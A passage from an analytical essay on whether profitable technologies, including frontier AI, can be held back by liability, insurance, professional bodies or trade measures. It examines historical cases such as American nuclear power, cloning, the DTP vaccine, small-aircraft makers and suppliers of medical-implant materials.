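The opposite error is also possible. If the chance of disaster were 10%, the expected harm would be 1,000 and society would lose 60 on balance. A builder that paid for none of the harm would still gain 40, so it would go ahead. Charging it for slightly more than 4% of the harm would stop it.

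The example gives the builder a larger share of the gains than the historical average. Without liability, the builder gains 40, which is about 4% of the 940 that society gains before any disaster. That share is above the top of the range Nordhaus found. At his central figure of 2.2%, the builder would gain about 21, and charging it for about a fifth of the harm would eliminate that gain.

The formula leaves out several things that matter for AI. The builder uses its own estimate of p, so a builder that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million expects to pay only $10 million for it, even with full liability. The builder may also be judgment-proof, with assets too small to pay for the harm it could cause. With assets of 500, it could pay at most 5% of a harm of 10,000, whatever a court ordered. And a builder that expects a rival to go ahead anyway may see little point in holding back.

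A government would also calculate differently. It might count every benefit to its citizens as its own, which would make s much larger than any company's, and it has some power to decide which harms it will pay for. If liability made AI unprofitable for companies, a government might take over the work. This is a serious objection to the view that removing the profit would be enough to stop AI development, though it makes the inevitability argument depend on what states want rather than on what AI earns.

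### How each mechanism changes the sum

Liability, insurance, professional bodies and trade measures change different terms of the formula. The last column of the table shows how large a change would cancel the builder's gain of 40 if nothing else changed.

| Mechanism | What it changes | Change that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Raises λ | λ rises from 0 to 0.4 |
| Insurance | Turns expected harm into a yearly price | A premium of 4 a year for ten years |
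| Professional bodies | Raise C, or reduce V by limiting use | C rises to 100, or V falls to 600 |
| Trade measures | Reduce V by closing markets, or cut off inputs | V falls to 600, or the builder cannot get the inputs |

Liability can also change how a builder works. Suppose that spending another 10 on safety would halve the chance of disaster. With no liability, the builder has no financial reason to spend it. If the law charges the builder for half of the harm, the builder expects to lose 10 without the extra spending and to gain 5 with it, so it builds the safer version. Full liability would still stop the builder, because it would expect to lose 20 even on the safer version.

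Insurance has the most effect when a builder is too optimistic about the risk. If the 1% chance of disaster is spread evenly over ten years and the builder is liable for all of the harm, an insurer would charge about 10 a year to cover expected claims, plus something for its own costs and profit. A builder that considers disaster almost impossible still has to pay that premium if its lenders insist on cover. But insurers charge only for what the builder might owe, so if the law makes it liable for nothing, the premium for this risk will be close to zero. If the policy excludes this risk, the builder carries it itself, which matters only if the builder, its lenders or its customers take the risk seriously.

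A professional body can raise costs by requiring more checks or making qualified staff harder to hire, and it can also limit use. If doctors, lawyers and engineers could not rely on a model in their work, the developer would lose those sales even if no rule restricted the model's development. In the example, losing 40% of the technology's value would reduce the builder's captured value to 60, which only just covers the cost.

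Closing foreign markets works in the same way. Cutting off an input is different, because a builder that cannot buy the chips at any price cannot build, however much the technology would be worth. Such a trade measure can work even though it leaves the builder's incentives in place, but those incentives give the builder every reason to look for another supplier.

Several small measures can add up. If λ rose to 0.2, costs rose by 10 and the technology's value fell by a tenth, the builder would exactly break even, although none of these changes alone would stop it. Premise 4 can therefore seem safer than it is if we look only for a single measure strong enough to stop AI.

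The real sums for frontier AI are much harder to estimate. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, which is roughly what they expect the company to earn in future after costs. For liability alone to cancel a gain that large, the expected payments would have to be similarly large, such as full liability for a 10% chance of $15 trillion in harm. Few companies could pay that much. But a developer deciding whether to train its next model can keep selling the models it already has, so its gain from training the next one is only the extra money that model would earn. That amount could be far smaller than $1.5 trillion, and a much smaller cost could then outweigh it.

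## How to tell whether a profitable technology was really held back

An abandoned technology is evidence against the inevitability argument only if someone would have profited from continuing to build it. Most inventions fail because they cost too much or nobody wants them, and those failures are not evidence of restraint. Four tests help to distinguish restraint from commercial failure.

| Test | What to find out | When the case is weak evidence |
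|---|---|---|
| Captured value | Whether those who held back gave up money they could have kept | Most of the benefit would have gone to other people |
| Cause | Whether the named mechanism stopped them | High costs or weak demand would have stopped them anyway |
| Substitute | Whether customers could get much the same thing another way | A similar product was available at a similar price |
| Duration and leakage | How long the restraint lasted, and whether the work went on elsewhere | It ended within a few years, or others simply carried on |

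Cost needs the most care because rules, lawsuits and insurance premiums all work by raising costs. A technology that was "too expensive" may therefore have been restrained, so we have to find out why it became expensive. A case that fails one test can still be useful. For example, a rule that stopped a technology with a good substitute did overcome the builders' interest in going ahead, but it might not have lasted if customers had had no alternative.

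### Two surveys of restraint

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, has looked for cases in which someone "might have expected to capture substantial value" from a technology but held back because of harm to others. According to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then choose a promising one and work through a set of questions about it.

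By October 2023, AI Impacts had investigated three cases. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone on nuclear power at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives. Its estimates for geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and for Covid-19 vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose are in the trillions of dollars.

Much of that value would have gone to society at large. Cleaner air saves many lives, for instance, but a power company cannot charge for it. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. It was unclear whether anyone stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects builders to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering,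 so the cases probably make restraint look easier than it would be for AI.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas covered many more cases in much less depth in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He distinguishes technologies that arrived late from those that people abandoned, and lists six kinds of delay.

| Reason for the delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody noticed an easy improvement | Weavers worked for 5,000 years before the flying shuttle of 1733 |
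| Uncertainty about the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
| Taste | American drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government policy | Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years |
| Infighting | Political and bureaucratic disputes held up India's nuclear weapons programme |
| Earlier technical choices | Early funding for other methods may have set back neural networks, the basis of today's AI, by decades |

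The sawmills are the most relevant of these cases to a profitable technology, because doubt about the law was apparently enough to keep investors away. The electric car is a weaker case. Early batteries gave it a short range, so it might have lost to petrol cars whatever drivers thought of its image.

Most of the abandoned projects on Maas's list are weapons or state programmes, such as radioactive "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments paid for these and few people expected to make money from them, so they are better evidence of what states will give up than of what companies will.

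Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint works because they see the technologies that were built and rarely hear about those that weren't. When they do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume it would never have worked. But he is not optimistic about restraining AI. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are absent or weaker in AI. The clearest difference is that AI developers already sell each model while they work on the next.

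### How the choice of cases biases the answer

Both surveys looked for cases of restraint, so they were bound to find some. The Mechanize essay looked for cases where restraint failed, and cited printing, machinery and encryption. Suppose governments and courts tried to hold back 100 profitable technologies and succeeded with ten. A researcher who studied only unbuilt technologies would find ten successes, and one who studied only technologies now in use would find 90 failures. To learn that the success rate was 10%, either researcher would need a list of attempts compiled without regard to how they ended.

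This bias matters less for testing the inevitability argument, because the argument is a general claim. If no realistic downside can outweigh the builders' gain, no profitable technology should ever have been held back, so one solid counterexample is enough to refute the argument. A low success rate would still matter for predicting what will happen to AI.

The more serious risk is accepting a false counterexample. People looking for cases of restraint can mistake a commercial failure for one. For example, AI Impacts' list of cases still to investigate includes airships, which lost their passengers to faster aeroplanes after some terrible accidents. People looking for cases where restraint failed can make the opposite mistake and count a technology as unstoppable because it eventually arrived, even if a rule delayed it by 30 years.

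### What nuclear power was worth to its builders

Nuclear power is a well-documented case that both sides of the debate cite. Fuel is cheap and construction accounts for most of the cost, so construction delays hurt a nuclear plant more than a gas plant.

American utilities ordered reactors rapidly in the 1960s. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) attributes this partly to fast-growing demand for electricity and partly to the fixed prices that General Electric and Westinghouse offered. But utilities ordered no plants between 1978 and the late 1990s and cancelled more than 100, including every one ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* (1998).

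By not building more nuclear plants, US utilities gave up less money than the scale of the industry suggests. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by Jeffrey Heninger, assumes that under different regulation American nuclear power could cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal power. Moving a fifth of US generation, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year, or 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost nothing. The public would benefit more than the utilities, with up to 20,000 fewer deaths from air pollution and about $30 billion less climate damage each year. Customers would also get much of the $16 billion, because state regulators usually set a utility's prices according to its costs.

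Germany is a clearer case of giving up captured value, because its reactors were already built. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, the government decided to close them all, and the last ones shut in April 2023. Heninger cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs. The cause is also clear, since the government ordered the closures.

### Why American construction stopped

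The cause of the American slowdown is much harder to establish. AI Impacts blames the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, especially for repeatedly changing the rules while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build.

But many utilities had already lost interest in building reactors. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that interest rates soared after the 1973 oil embargo while forecasts of electricity demand fell sharply. Both were especially bad for nuclear plants, which take years to build. At 10% interest, a dollar borrowed at the start of a project grows to a debt of $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* records that utilities had deferred 70 reactors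 and cancelled nine by the end of September 1974. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) reports that 40% of all US cancellations happened before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Liability is an unlikely cause, because the Price-Anderson Act already limited what the industry could owe for an accident.

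In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each party contributed to high costs. They modelled the difference between a well-run American plant of 1987 and a typical one, which cost $1.31 billion more. They attributed about 22% of the difference to the regulator and about 41% to the design and management team. These shares depend on assumptions about how competent each party was. The shares also leave out much of the cost of regulation, because the well-run plant had to follow the same rules.

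The effects of regulation and management on costs are hard to separate. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Kavlak and colleagues, 2020) found that "soft" factors such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. Records from the period, which Forsyth and colleagues cite, attribute most of the increase to reviews, inspections, tests and similar work, which could be classed as either management overhead or regulatory compliance.

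Coal plants are a useful comparison because they faced the same interest rates and the same fall in expected demand. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with local opposition making reactors more expensive. Most likely, weak demand and expensive credit ended the boom in the mid-1970s, and regulation and opposition then raised costs so much that orders did not return. Nuclear power therefore only partly passes the cause test.

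### French costs and the lessons of building

France kept building reactors through the same years. After the 1973 oil crisis, its government announced a huge nuclear programme without a debate in parliament, and nuclear power now supplies about 70% of the country's electricity.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* describes cost data for 349 reactors in seven countries. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) uses these data to calculate learning rates, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total capacity ever built doubles. For a cost curve C = a·x^b, where x is that total capacity, the learning rate is 1 − 2^b. In every country that started building reactors early, costs fell at first as the world built more reactors, then began to rise in the late 1960s or the 1970s.

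| Country | Change in cost per doubling, before the reversal | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −23% | +94% |
| France | −34% | +28% |
| West Germany | −28% | +82% |
| Japan | −35% | +56% |
| South Korea | started building later | −33% |

A reactor costing $1,000 per kilowatt would cost $593 per kilowatt after two doublings at the earlier American rate, and $3,764 at the later rate.

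Koomey and colleagues dispute the data. Many of the early American reactors were small demonstration plants, whose costs are a poor guide to those of large ones. The official French accounts give a total of €73 billion, but the real total was about €106 billion because they left out €10 billion of construction costs and a good deal of interest. The South Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility, and nobody independent has audited them. These are good reasons to distrust the exact rates. But the missing €10 billion would raise French construction costs by only about 14%, while American costs rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt (Pielke 2026, *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*). Such a large increase was probably not inherent in the technology.

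Korzekwa concludes from the nuclear case that limits on deployment can slow development. Companies learn by building, so when they build fewer plants they learn less, costs stay high and customers order even fewer. This cannot be why American costs began to rise, because they started rising while construction was still booming. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that later plants of the same design cost more than the first.

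The idea is a much better fit for the long gap that followed. Utilities in Georgia built two reactors at Plant Vogtle, the first new ones in the United States for decades. The project finished about seven years late and cost nearly $35 billion instead of $14 billion, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026). South Korea kept building reactors, with one utility in charge of everything, and its reported costs fell.

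Korzekwa is very uncertain whether the same would happen with AI, since developers might make progress towards dangerous systems while deploying very little, for example by testing new models inside the company. But they would still need money, and a rule that kept a model off the market would remove revenue that could help pay for the next one.

### Substitutes, leakage and the nuclear revival

Nuclear power had substitutes, because electricity from coal is identical to electricity from uranium. Those substitutes had owners who wanted nuclear power to fail. A preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), found that fossil-fuel companies gave more to American congressional campaigns after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and that members who received the money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of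 parliament sponsored by mining unions made more speeches against it. This may help to explain why American reactor orders did not resume after Chernobyl, but not why they had stopped eight years earlier.

The restraint on nuclear power lasted for decades. The United States completed no reactor begun between 1978 and 2013, when work started on two reactors at Vogtle. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected a return to nuclear power.

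Other countries carried on with nuclear power, and Pielke reports that China's nuclear output grew by almost 800% in two decades from a very low base. Little of that growth is leakage in the strict sense, since a reactor in China cannot supply a factory in Ohio. AI would leak more easily, because a model trained in one country can serve customers in another over the internet unless a trade measure prevents it.

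Pendleton, Levite and Dalton explain in *New Nuclear Responsibility* that American interest in nuclear power has revived largely because technology companies need electricity for AI. US electricity demand grew by only 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020, according to *Financing the Nuclear Future*, and is now rising much faster. Delays and cost overruns ended earlier revivals and could end this one too. Still, the revival suggests that weak demand helped cause the long pause, and that restraint may not last once there are rich customers.

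### The substitutes objection

Barnett and colleagues have a strong reply to the example of nuclear power: reactors had good substitutes. They argue that restraint fails when a technology has no good substitutes and brings large gains quickly, as nuclear weapons did.

They accept human cloning as an exception but discount it because its gains would come slowly. To clone a mammal, scientists put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose nucleus they have removed, and then implant the embryo. Scottish researchers used this method to produce Dolly the sheep in 1996. Many countries have since banned using it to make babies, and no birth of a cloned human has been confirmed.

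That is a long period of restraint with no known leakage, but cloning is weak evidence because it fails the test of captured value, which is a simpler reason than slow gains. It probably wouldn't have made much money. Most people who need help to have a child can use other fertility treatments, and so many cloned animals die before or soon after birth that a clinic would risk ruinous lawsuits.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, calls the objection unfalsifiable in *Technocalvinism*. Whenever people hold a technology back, defenders of the objection can say that the technology never offered a decisive advantage. This criticism is fair if they judge the advantage afterwards, but if they judge it in advance, the objection can be tested. For instance, it implies that restraint should weaken when substitutes become scarce. Germany lost much of its gas supply after Russia invaded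 Ukraine in 2022, yet it delayed its last reactor closures only slightly. This is a partial test at best, because coal was still available.

Drago also argues that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors had supported it through years of losses. He hopes investors will do the same for AI that assists workers, so that it can compete with AI that replaces them. The example is persuasive, but renewable energy took decades to become competitive, and nobody yet knows whether assistive AI could keep up with AI that replaces workers.

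Even nuclear weapons are a less clear example than they seem. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Some of those states had a substitute, a nuclear-armed ally that promised to defend them, which supports the objection. Others, such as Sweden and Switzerland, gave up their programmes without belonging to any alliance.

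Most states that considered nuclear weapons did without them, but nine have them. If restraint worked equally well on frontier AI, most developers would stop and a few would continue, which might slow progress but would not end it.

### Whether less capable AI is a substitute

The AI that people already use may be a substitute for frontier AI. If a rule stopped work on the next model, customers would keep the current ones and lose only the improvement. For many uses that loss would be small. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hardly anyone chose OpenAI's "thinking" models in the first year they were available, which suggests that many users were content with less than the best.

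Long tasks are different. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model must get every step right and cannot correct its mistakes. The table compares a model that gets 95% of steps right with one that gets 99% right.

| Steps in the task | Older model (95% per step) | Newer model (99% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Both models can answer a simple question, but only the newer one has a reasonable chance of finishing a 100-step job. Real models can catch some of their errors, so the true gap may be smaller. Even so, an older model is a good substitute only on short tasks, and frontier developers most want to sell long ones.

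An older model is also a poor substitute for a newer one when the customer needs to beat a rival. An army or a trading firm judges its AI against what its rivals have, so it would pay a great deal for a small lead. A rule that held back only some of these customers would give the others that lead, but if it held back all of them, nobody would fall behind by keeping the older model.

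## Liability in vaccines, small aircraft and medical implants

Liability can drive a firm out of a profitable business even if no court ever orders it to pay. In the 1980s and early 1990s, fear of lawsuits helped to shrink the American childhood vaccine, small aircraft and medical implant industries, although nobody had banned their products. Congress eventually passed a law to limit liability in each industry.

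### How lawsuits affect a firm in advance

A firm that expects lawsuits first has to estimate the damages it may owe. Suppose it earns $1 on each unit it sells, and one unit in 100,000 leads to an award of $200,000. Its expected damages are $2 a unit, so it must raise the price by at least $1, make the product safer or stop selling it.

The firm must also pay its lawyers, and American courts rarely make the losing side reimburse those fees. Managers who cannot tell whether they will owe $1 million or $1 billion may also give up a small profit rather than risk the whole company. Suppliers face the same choice, and a supplier that earns very little from a product has little reason to keep selling materials for it.

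American manufacturers became more exposed to lawsuits after 1963, when the California Supreme Court adopted strict liability for defective products. Courts across the country soon followed, according to GAO's *General Aviation* (2001). Injured customers still had to show that the product was defective.

### The whooping-cough vaccine

The DTP vaccine protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). In the 1970s and 1980s, many American parents came to believe it had caused their children's disabilities and developmental delays. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) records that families brought only nine lawsuits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that it could owe damages of 200 times its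 annual sales.

That was Lederle's estimate of what it might have to pay, not what courts had awarded. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a narrower figure from the public health official Alan Hinman, who said that lawsuits in 1984 claimed $1.3 billion. This was more than 20 times the year's sales at the market price of $2.80 a dose, or at least $56 for every dose sold. If courts had awarded a twentieth of that sum, the manufacturers would have lost all their revenue from the year's sales.

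The lawsuits could have this effect whether or not the vaccine had caused the injuries. Vaxopedia accepts that the vaccine caused more pain, fever and local reactions than its later replacement, but denies that the lawsuits proved it unsafe.

The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that the two manufacturers that withdrew, Wyeth and Connaught, were still making the vaccine for existing government and hospital contracts, and that Wyeth was selling it to Lederle at cost. Wyeth could evidently still make the vaccine but no longer wanted to market it, which suggests that production costs were not the main problem.

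Because so few sellers were left, production problems at Lederle in 1984 led to a shortage. The Centers for Disease Control recommended postponing booster shots so that every infant could have the first three doses. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaccines* attributed the production cuts partly to manufacturers' growing difficulty buying liability insurance. The shortage ended when one of the companies resumed production.

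Lederle's price for the DTP vaccine reached $11.40 a dose in 1986, about four times the market price two years earlier. Manning (1996) estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had left about a million fewer children properly immunised with the DTP and polio vaccines, even though most parents wanted the vaccines and most doctors recommended them.

### The no-fault fund

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which created a no-fault compensation scheme. A family files a claim against the government, and a court official called a special master normally decides it within 240 days.

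An official table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they should appear. If a child's injury matches the table, the family does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and the government must pay unless it can prove that something else did. The scheme covers medical costs and lost earnings and pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays the family's lawyers, even when a reasonable claim fails. The money comes from a tax on every dose.

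A family that rejects the decision can still sue the manufacturer, but the Act bars claims over unavoidable side effects if the manufacturer prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that this bars any claim that a vaccine's design was defective. The Court reasoned that Congress could hardly have expected to bring manufacturers back by taxing their vaccines while leaving them exposed to design claims.

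The Act replaced much of the manufacturers' unpredictable cost with a fixed one. Pink Sheet later reported that Lederle had cut its price four times, to $5.41 a dose. Even with the $4.56 tax, the total of $9.97 was 13% below the 1986 price. Lederle's representative, who had an interest in praising a law that protected his company, said it had made every cut because families were filing fewer lawsuits and the compensation scheme existed.

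Some manufacturers might have left without the lawsuits. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, found that high fixed costs and competition tend to leave only one or a few producers of each vaccine in the United States. Their explanation fits the long-term decline in the number of vaccine companies better than the events of 1984, because competition normally pushes prices down before firms leave, and the price of DTP rose sharply. But a company with few rivals can also charge more, so the higher price doesn't prove that lawsuits were the only cause.

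Vaccine manufacturers were easy to drive out of the market because they captured little of the value their vaccines created. The American Prospect reported in 1991 that childhood vaccines save about $10 for every $1 spent, while manufacturers' returns are limited and uncertain. At that ratio, a $2.80 dose saves society about $28. If the manufacturer kept 56 cents as profit, a generous 20% of the price, expected damages equal to 2% of the benefit would eliminate that profit.

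### Why small-aircraft production collapsed

General aviation is civil flying other than by airlines, mostly in small aircraft. American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to GAO. Between 1978 and 1988, employment in the industry fell by 65%.

An aircraft can fly for 30 years or more, and until 1994 no federal law limited how long after selling one a manufacturer could be sued. Manufacturers were therefore paying for crashes of aircraft they had sold decades earlier. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, according to a study that its trade association commissioned.

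The three main manufacturers of single-engine aircraft, Beech, Cessna and Piper, said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 for each aircraft they built. The average new single-engine piston aircraft sold for nearly $112,000 in 1990. The liability cost per aircraft was so high partly because sales had collapsed. At the 1978 level of production, the $210 million liability bill would have come to about $12,000 an aircraft. Spread over the roughly 2,500 aircraft shipped in 1985 (AIN, 2024), it comes to $84,000 each.

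Higher prices could reduce sales, which would leave fewer new aircraft to cover the liability costs of old ones and push prices up further. A recession could also have reduced sales, making liability look far more expensive per aircraft even if nobody had filed another lawsuit.

Cessna dropped several models from its 1986 range, including the 152, a popular training aircraft. In January 1986, Australian Aviation's *Is Liability Insurance Ruining US GA* (1986) predicted that fear of claims over old aircraft might lead Cessna's new owner, General Dynamics, to give up light single-engine aircraft altogether. Cessna halted production of piston aircraft later that year. Beech had also closed most of its single-engine lines by the end of 1986, and Piper was bankrupt by 1991.

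After Cessna halted production, it could still be sued over the aircraft it had already sold. A manufacturer deciding whether to build another aircraft should count only the extra liability from that aircraft, which was probably much less than $70,000. But old claims could use up the money it needed for new models, and each new aircraft would expose the manufacturer to lawsuits for as long as anyone flew it.

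Several other causes contributed. The economy was in recession in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. Some people who might have learned to fly took up boating or skiing instead.

The boom of the 1970s had also left a large supply of used aircraft, and new ones offered few improvements over them. From 1989 to 1992, people registered more kit-built single-engine aircraft than new ones from the traditional manufacturers. Because people could fly kit-built or used aircraft instead, liability restrained the production of new factory-made aircraft much more than it restrained flying.

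The timing suggests that liability was not the only cause. Shipments had fallen by about 86% by 1985, before Cessna's halt, over a period that included two recessions. The six specialists GAO asked about the decline considered the price of new aircraft the biggest factor. Liability contributed to that price, but the figures don't show how much of the decline it caused.

### The 1994 law and the partial recovery

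The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars lawsuits against a manufacturer over accidents that happen more than 18 years after it delivered the aircraft. The law covers aircraft with up to 20 seats, and each new part has its own 18-year period. The average single-engine aircraft in use in 1994 was about 28 years old, so the limit protected manufacturers from claims over many aircraft still flying.

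One large manufacturer told GAO that it was defending about 80 lawsuits, down from about 900 in the early 1980s. Cessna began making piston aircraft again in 1996. Annual shipments of all general aviation aircraft tripled to 2,816 in 2000, and shipments of piston aircraft almost quadrupled. The trade association also reported more than 25,000 new manufacturing jobs.

The strong economy of the 1990s helped, as did fractional ownership, in which several people or companies buy shares in an aircraft. But fractional ownership mostly involved business jets, so it explains little of the growth in piston aircraft. The new law probably explains more of that growth, particularly because Cessna had promised to resume production if Congress passed it.

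Even so, the industry shipped only about 16% as many aircraft in 2000 as in 1978. According to Aviation Consumer, Cessna had promised more than 2,000 piston aircraft a year, but by GAO's count Cessna had shipped only 3,000 in total since reopening its production lines. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by 25% after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were making more advanced models. Either liability was only one cause of the decline, or the industry had lost customers that a change in the law could not bring back.

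### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Implant makers lost their suppliers because of lawsuits over products that most of them did not make. Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants, and regulators approved its product in 1983. Surgeons later found that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits.

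The implant maker was bankrupt and could not pay much, so patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from it was a few thousand dollars.

DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each lawsuit cost it over $61,000 on average, which equals its revenue from the material in more than a million implants. The company had always warned buyers that it did not make the material for medical use, and this helped it win in court.

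At about the same time, thousands of women sued over silicone breast implants, blaming leaks for joint soreness and other pain. Dow Corning, one of the main manufacturers, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. The women also sued its parent companies, Dow Chemical and Corning, and other silicone suppliers such as General Electric.

DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, generally defined as those left in the body for more than 30 days. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only to companies that agreed to cover the supplier's legal losses and could prove they had the money or insurance to do so. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers lost suppliers too, although the lawsuits concerned other products.

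Galasso and Luo explain this with a simple model. A supplier sells the same material to implant makers and to a much larger group of other customers. Each implant maker would pay up to some amount between 0 and 1 for a unit, with every amount equally likely. The material costs nothing to produce, but each unit sold for implants brings an expected legal loss of l.

At a price of p, the share of implant makers that buy is 1 − p, so the supplier's profit from implants is (p − l)(1 − p). The profit is highest when p = (1 + l)/2.

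| Expected legal loss per unit (l) | Best price | Share of implant makers that buy | Supplier's profit from implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 1 or more | No price is worthwhile | None | None |

When l reaches 1, the supplier would have to charge more than any implant maker would pay, so it leaves the market. If its other customers bring in 99 times as much profit as the implant makers, it loses only 1% of its original profit by leaving, but its departure may end the implant makers' business. The model leaves out other sources of the material, which some large and foreign companies managed to find.

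### What happened to implant research

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Their data covered 46,645 patents in almost 2,700 narrow categories. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients might have avoided those products after hearing about the failures.

They used a method called difference-in-differences. If patenting in implants and other devices followed similar trends before 1990 and then diverged, the gap is an estimate of the lawsuits' effect. A typical implant category would have had about 1.54 patents a year if it had kept pace with other devices. The actual figure was 0.56 lower, a fall of 36%.

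The gap opened in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left. It was smallest for the six companies with the most patents, which could more easily insure their suppliers or find new ones abroad. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration to sell implants in the riskiest class of device also fell, by about 50%, although that estimate is less precise.

Foreign firms sold implants to the same American patients but could buy from suppliers that American lawyers found harder to sue. Patents by American firms fell significantly more than patents by foreign firms, and hospital records showed no significant drop in implant operations. These findings suggest that the shortage of materials, rather than fear among patients, caused much of the decline in patents. Suppliers did not reduce their own research on the plastics, presumably because most of their customers were in other industries.

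Most of the value of the lost research would have gone to people other than the device makers. For four common types of implant, including pacemakers and artificial hips, Galasso and Luo estimated an annual loss of $11.9 billion. Device makers' share was $1.2 billion, about a tenth, and most of the rest fell on patients, doctors and hospitals. The total was $4.1 billion under a more cautious assumption about how many hospitals would have used the new devices. Galasso and Luo treat these figures as illustrations, and the estimates don't fully count the harm people avoided because fewer implants failed.

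Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, after several attempts at wider reform had failed, including a bill that President Clinton vetoed in 1996. The act leaves implant makers liable but protects suppliers of materials and components if they took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and what they supplied was not defective. A supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case early, before legal costs build up.

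Implant patenting recovered relative to patenting for other devices within four or five years. The law may not be the only cause, since implant makers had also found new materials and offered their suppliers better protection. Patenting did not rise above its old level afterwards, so the companies apparently never made up for the research they had missed.

### When liability leads to more research

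Liability can also lead companies to do more research by giving them an incentive to make products safer. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Companies with higher liability costs did more research and innovation when expected liability was low to moderate, but less when it was very high.

At the average level of liability in the study's sample, liability was associated with 15% more research and development relative to the size of the business, equivalent to a company spending 2.3% of its sales on research instead of 2%. The association was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing methods, as we would expect if companies were trying to make their products safer. But the study compared different companies at one time, so other differences between them may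 explain part of the association.

An earlier study by Galasso and Luo supports the same conclusion. When American states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patents for medical devices fell, probably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that reduced the risk of injury.

Galasso and Luo's most recent paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), combined records of lawsuits and new products at leading device companies. They found that companies introduced fewer new products in the categories where people had sued, even if those companies were not defendants. The companies did not cut back in other categories or file fewer patents. In this case, liability slowed deployment but left development, at least as measured by patents, largely unchanged.

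These results are consistent if the effect of liability depends on who has to pay and what they can do about the risk. An implant maker can redesign its product, but DuPont knew little about how its customers used the plastic and could avoid lawsuits only by refusing to sell it. Liability is likely to redirect research towards safety when it is moderate and falls on a company that controls the design, and likely to stop the work when it is heavy and falls on a supplier with no such control.

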